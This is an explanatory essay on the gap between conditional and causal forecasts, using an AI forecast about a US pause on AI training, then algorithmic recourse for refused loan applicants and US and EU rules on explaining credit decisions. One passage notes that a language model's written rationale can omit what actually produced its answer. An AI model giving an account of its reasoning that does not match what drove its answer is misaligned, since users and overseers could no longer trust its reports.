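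## Practice: forecasts used to choose an action

Bringing in the boats doesn't change the wind, so a harbour master needs only an accurate forecast of it. A government that wants to prevent a disaster also needs to know what its action would change, and even an accurate forecast can mislead it about that. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a 2026 post by FutureSearch, which sells AI-generated forecasts, opens with an example.

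The post's author imagined being a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a pause on training the most advanced AI models, and asked the language model Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than a billion dollars of damage. The model's estimate was about 62 per cent if the United States passed such a pause before the end of 2026, and 8 per cent if it didn't.

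Opus 5's written rationale doesn't support the conclusion most people would draw, that a pause makes a disaster nearly eight times more likely. Opus 5 gave a pause only a 1.5 per cent chance of passing. The rationale was that an unwilling president and Congress would pass one within weeks only after some great shock, which would also make damage likely.

### Two forecasts and a missing arrow

Opus 5 gave *conditional forecasts*, which are the chances of an outcome among the futures in which a pause does or doesn't happen. The policymaker needs *causal forecasts*, which are the chances if someone imposes a pause or blocks it. The causal graph has three possible arrows:

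- shock → pause
- shock → disaster
- pause → disaster

Opus 5's rationale contains the first two. The policymaker's decision depends on the third, but the two conditional forecasts don't determine how strong it is or even whether a pause raises or lowers the risk.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a shock occurs in 95 per cent of futures with a pause and 5 per cent of those without. With a 1.5 per cent chance of a pause, the overall chance of a shock is 6.35 per cent. The table compares a world in which the pause does nothing with one in which it reduces the damage after a shock.

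| | Pause does nothing | Pause helps after a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster after a shock, with a pause | 65% | 65% |
| Disaster after a shock, without a pause | 65% | 80% |
| Disaster if there is no shock | 5% | 4.2% |
| **Conditional forecast if a pause passes** | 62% | 62% |
| **Conditional forecast if no pause passes** | 8% | 8% |
| **Causal forecast if someone imposes a pause** | 8.8% | 8.1% |
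| **Causal forecast if someone blocks a pause** | 8.8% | 9.0% |

The conditional forecast of 62 per cent in the first column is 0.95 × 65 + 0.05 × 5. The causal forecasts use the 6.35 per cent chance of a shock in both cases, because imposing a pause doesn't cause a shock. In the second column, a policymaker who opposed the pause because of the 62 per cent forecast would increase the risk.

A sentence naming the pathway would prevent this mistake: "If a pause passes, the risk is 62 per cent, because a pause would probably follow a shock, and the shock would cause the damage." The reader can see that the number isn't an estimate of what a pause would do. But the sentence doesn't show which column is right, so the forecaster also has to estimate the third arrow.

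A model's written rationale can leave out what produced its answer, so the policymaker shouldn't rely on it completely. The policymaker can check it by asking for the two forecasts again, assuming that the shock has already happened. If the 54-point gap disappears, the shock accounted for it. In the second column, the gap would become 15 points in favour of the pause.

### FutureSearch's decision forecasts

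FutureSearch's remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible choice. The user supplies the outcome and the choices, such as donating $0, $100 or $1,000 to an organisation. The company instructs its forecaster to imagine that it is in the room with the decision maker, who will decide soon, and to count every consequence of each choice, including how other people react.

The company calls the results *decision forecasts*. It says they work when four conditions hold:

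- **Someone specific is deciding.** With a committee, the forecaster starts to think about the politics that would lead to each decision instead of the decision's effects.
- **The decider supplies the context.** Without it, a forecaster often has little to add.
- **The decision is soon.** Otherwise the forecaster has to predict how the world will change before anyone decides.
- **The decision is hard to reverse.** If a law that fails this month will probably pass next month, the two alternatives are hardly different.

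The second condition may matter more than FutureSearch suggests. Suppose a funder rejects a grant application after hearing privately that the applicant's laboratory is about to close. A forecaster who doesn't know this could infer from the rejection that something is wrong, and so blame the rejection for the laboratory's failure. A forecaster who knows everything the funder knows learns nothing more from the decision.

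The company describes its method as having "No do-calculus, no graph, no variables to control for". The post's author took inspiration from human forecasters, who can give causal advice in conversation without a formal diagram in mind. Omitting the graph is reasonable when nobody knows the right one, since a wrong graph would also mislead, but it leaves the user without a list of pathways to check. The model is told to reason about effects, and its written rationale is the user's only sign that it did.

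*The shared world model behind every forecast* describes a system FutureSearch uses in its ordinary forecasts. The system looks for drivers common to many future events and adjusts forecasts to agree with them. It might find common causes like the shock, but a list of shared drivers doesn't by itself show what a decision would change.

According to FutureSearch's documentation, *Decision*, users can still control some pathways in words by replacing the standard assumptions. For example, they can specify that no other funder will step in if they reject an application. Suppose a study has a 60 per cent chance of publication with a grant and 45 per cent without one, because another funder might pay for it. The grant adds 15 percentage points. If no other funder can step in and the chance without a grant is only 20 per cent, the grant adds 40 points. Both are causal forecasts, but the second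 excludes the path through other funders. The post's author admits they once thought a donation had a single, well-defined effect.

The evidence for the method's quality is thin. FutureSearch says that, judging by the reasoning it has observed, the method appears to work as well as a great human forecaster giving advice. It also claims to have effectively removed the risk that users mistake a correlation for an effect. The post supports these claims with the underlying forecaster's track record and a case study on grants, but it doesn't measure the method against human advisers or known effects. The documentation describes a case study with forecasts for 18 proposals at three funding levels. Each proposal can receive at most one of these levels, so at least two of its three forecasts will never be tested.

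The company acknowledges that it didn't fix its opening example. Congress isn't a single decision-maker, and a pause that fails one month could pass the next.

### When a good record is enough

Some users may feel that they don't need a causal explanation if a forecaster has a good record. If someone's 80 per cent forecasts come true 80 per cent of the time, that shows they are well calibrated at that level, which a plausible story can't show. Mechanisms are easy to invent and hard to check. Causal diagrams have made people's answers worse in several experiments, and the Bank of England's staff came to rely more on statistical models after becoming dissatisfied with their main structural model.

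A forecaster's track record can also include predictions about the effects of actions. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives a treatment, so researchers can measure the treatment's effect without knowing how it works. Correctly predicting the results of a hundred such trials would be a better reason to trust a forecaster's next causal forecast than a neat diagram of the causal pathway.

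This is a strong argument, but it requires a record of predicting effects, and most forecasters have a record only of predicting outcomes. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk had a good record, but it would have been a dangerous guide to treatment. Opus 5's forecasts of 62 and 8 per cent could be perfectly calibrated and still be useless to the policymaker.

A good record on decision forecasts can be misleading. A funder might give grants only to strong applicants, 70 per cent of whom succeed with or without the money. Weak applicants get nothing, and 30 per cent of them succeed. A forecaster who tells every applicant "70 per cent with a grant, 30 per cent without" will be right about both groups, but will wrongly imply that a grant raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, when those grants have no effect.

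The funder could check the forecast effects of its grants by choosing between similar applicants by lottery and, over enough grants, comparing the success of winners and losers. Without something like a lottery, it is hard to build a record of whether such forecasts were right. *Forecasting the way I think about it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to asking forecasters to isolate a policy's effect with all else equal, because a world in which only the policy changes will never occur, so nobody can score the forecast. FutureSearch partly avoids this objection by letting everyone else react, so that each alternative could happen. The difference between two alternatives still can't be observed in any single case.

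The same problem arises with statistical models that estimate effects directly. *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning* (Rehill and Biddle, 2023) examines *causal forests*, which combine many decision trees to estimate how a policy's effect varies between people. These models produce causal estimates, but they are black boxes. Rehill and Biddle argue that analysts need to see how such a model works to find mistakes, such as a variable that should not have been in the data, and that people affected by the policy need to see how it works to hold the government to account.

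Their case study also shows that making a model more transparent can make it less accurate. They used a causal forest to estimate the effects of a hypothetical change to the school leaving age in Australia. The usual tools for explaining predictions suited the causal forest poorly, and replacing it with a model simple enough to understand increased the error by an unacceptable amount. When a causal model has been tested by experiment, its users may therefore do better to keep it, even if it is a black box.

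So a record is enough when the action can't affect the outcome, as with the boats, or when the record comes from experiments on similar actions. A national pause on AI training has no such record, so the policymaker has to rely on an account of what a pause would do, and should want to see the steps in that account.

### Advice for someone refused credit

A person who is refused a loan also wants to change the outcome. *Algorithmic recourse* means giving such people a way to reverse an automated decision by changing something about their circumstances.

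Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income to twice her savings, both in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 100. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 20 scores 80, so the lender refuses her.

American lenders usually explain refusals with *reason codes*, short standard phrases for the factors that cost an applicant the most points. The order of the reasons depends on whom the applicant is compared with. In one example, applicants who just pass have an average income of 56 and savings of 23. Compared with them, a refused applicant loses 16 points on income and 6 on savings, so income comes first. Compared with the average applicant, who has an income of 44 and savings of 26, she loses 4 points on income and 12 on savings, so savings come first. The official commentary on the American rules accepts either comparison. Both lists describe the score correctly,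 but neither shows how much she would have to change to be approved.

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) defines a *counterfactual explanation* as a minimal change to the input that would lead to a different decision. It gives the example of an applicant who would have received a loan if they had asked for $16,000 less. The applicant in the earlier example would have passed with an income of 60 or with savings of 30.

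Experiments with invented salary predictions found that readers tend to take counterfactual explanations as advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that this advice can be bad because it ignores how one feature affects another. A counterfactual explanation changes one input and leaves the others the same, but when a person changes her income, her savings may change too.

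In this example, the result depends on how much her savings change for each extra $1,000 of income. A promotion in her current job might let her save more, but if she took a better-paid job in an expensive city, she might have to spend her savings on rent. The table shows what happens if she follows the explanation and raises her income from 40 to 60.

| Change in savings per extra $1,000 of income | Savings at an income of 60 | Score | Rise in income she really needs |
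|---|---|---|---|
| +$500 | 30 | 120 | $10,000 |
| None | 20 | 100 | $20,000 |
| −$250 | 15 | 90 | $40,000 |
| −$500 | 10 | 80 | No rise is enough |

The explanation is faithful to the lender's model in every row, but it is correct advice only in the second. In the first row, she would do twice as much as necessary. In the last two, she would earn $20,000 more and the lender would refuse her again.

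Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore want recourse recommendations to be interventions instead of changes to the form. The lender would search for the easiest action that leads to approval once its effects on other features are included. In the first row, that might be a $10,000 raise.

But the lender has to know which row the applicant is in. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) shows that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true structural equations. It proposes choosing actions that will probably work, either by averaging over plausible equations or by using the average effect of the action on similar people. Both methods account for uncertainty that a single number ignores, but an average over similar people may not suit an applicant who knows that her next job would be in an expensive city. An explanation that states the assumption, such as "You need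 $20,000 more income if your savings stay the same," could help her more.

Advice can also help the applicant get the loan without making her more likely to repay it. She could borrow $10,000 from a cousin and show it in her bank account for a month. Her score would then be 100, and she would get the loan. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) argues that recourse should recommend only actions that improve the real outcome as well as the prediction. One reason is that if enough people borrow money to show as savings, savings will predict repayment less well, the lender will fit a new model and the old advice will stop working.

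This is stricter than Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera's requirement, because it depends on knowing what causes repayment as well as how features affect each other. It also protects the lender. An applicant who only wants the loan may prefer the trick, although she could end up with a debt she can't repay.

### What the law requires lenders to disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle a refused credit applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons for a refusal by a scoring system must be factors that the system actually scored. The lender must disclose such a reason, for example the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to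 explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

These rules forbid rationalisations. If a lender's model refused an applicant because her car was old, the lender can't give her a more sensible reason that the model didn't use. But the rules don't require a car's age to affect whether people repay.

European law has moved in a similar direction. Legal scholars long disagreed about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. Selbst and Powles argued in 2017 that the regulation's other rights together still required an explanation.

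The EU Court of Justice settled much of this on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling requires the company to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must submit it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

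Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the discrepancy between the actual assessment and the result the customer received, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness the standard here too. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to give the customer a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This explanation is about the data in the assessment. The press release doesn't mention whether she could make such a change or what else would change if she did.

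Under the EU's AI Act, a person can also demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that used an AI system, covering the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). This right applies to decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

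Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act that summer, but FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the amendment kept this general date and postponed only certain parts. For Annex III systems, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027, but not Article 86.

The right may still be weak for a while. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until December 2027. The amended text on EUR-Lex also exempts high-risk systems in use before the new rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

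For consumer credit, Article 86 may not matter much. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that this excludes credit scoring, because the GDPR and the EU's new consumer credit directive already cover it. The directive applies more widely than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, because it only requires that the credit assessment involve automated processing. But according to the paper, it is far from clear what the right to explanation includes.

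| Rule | What the refused person can learn | Does it require causes in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| US adverse-action rules | The principal factors that the lender actually used | No |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Which personal data the company used, and how | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, on its wording |

There are good reasons to require only the model's grounds. A lender knows its own model, or can run it, but often doesn't know what makes people repay or how a new job would affect an applicant's savings. An applicant who knows the grounds can also correct a wrong entry or challenge an unlawful factor without causal knowledge.

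However, she can't safely use them to plan. A lender could tell the applicant in the table's last row that an income of $60,000 would have been enough. This would be true of the model, and it is the kind of information the EU court suggested. But she could take the better-paid job in the expensive city and still get the same score of 80.
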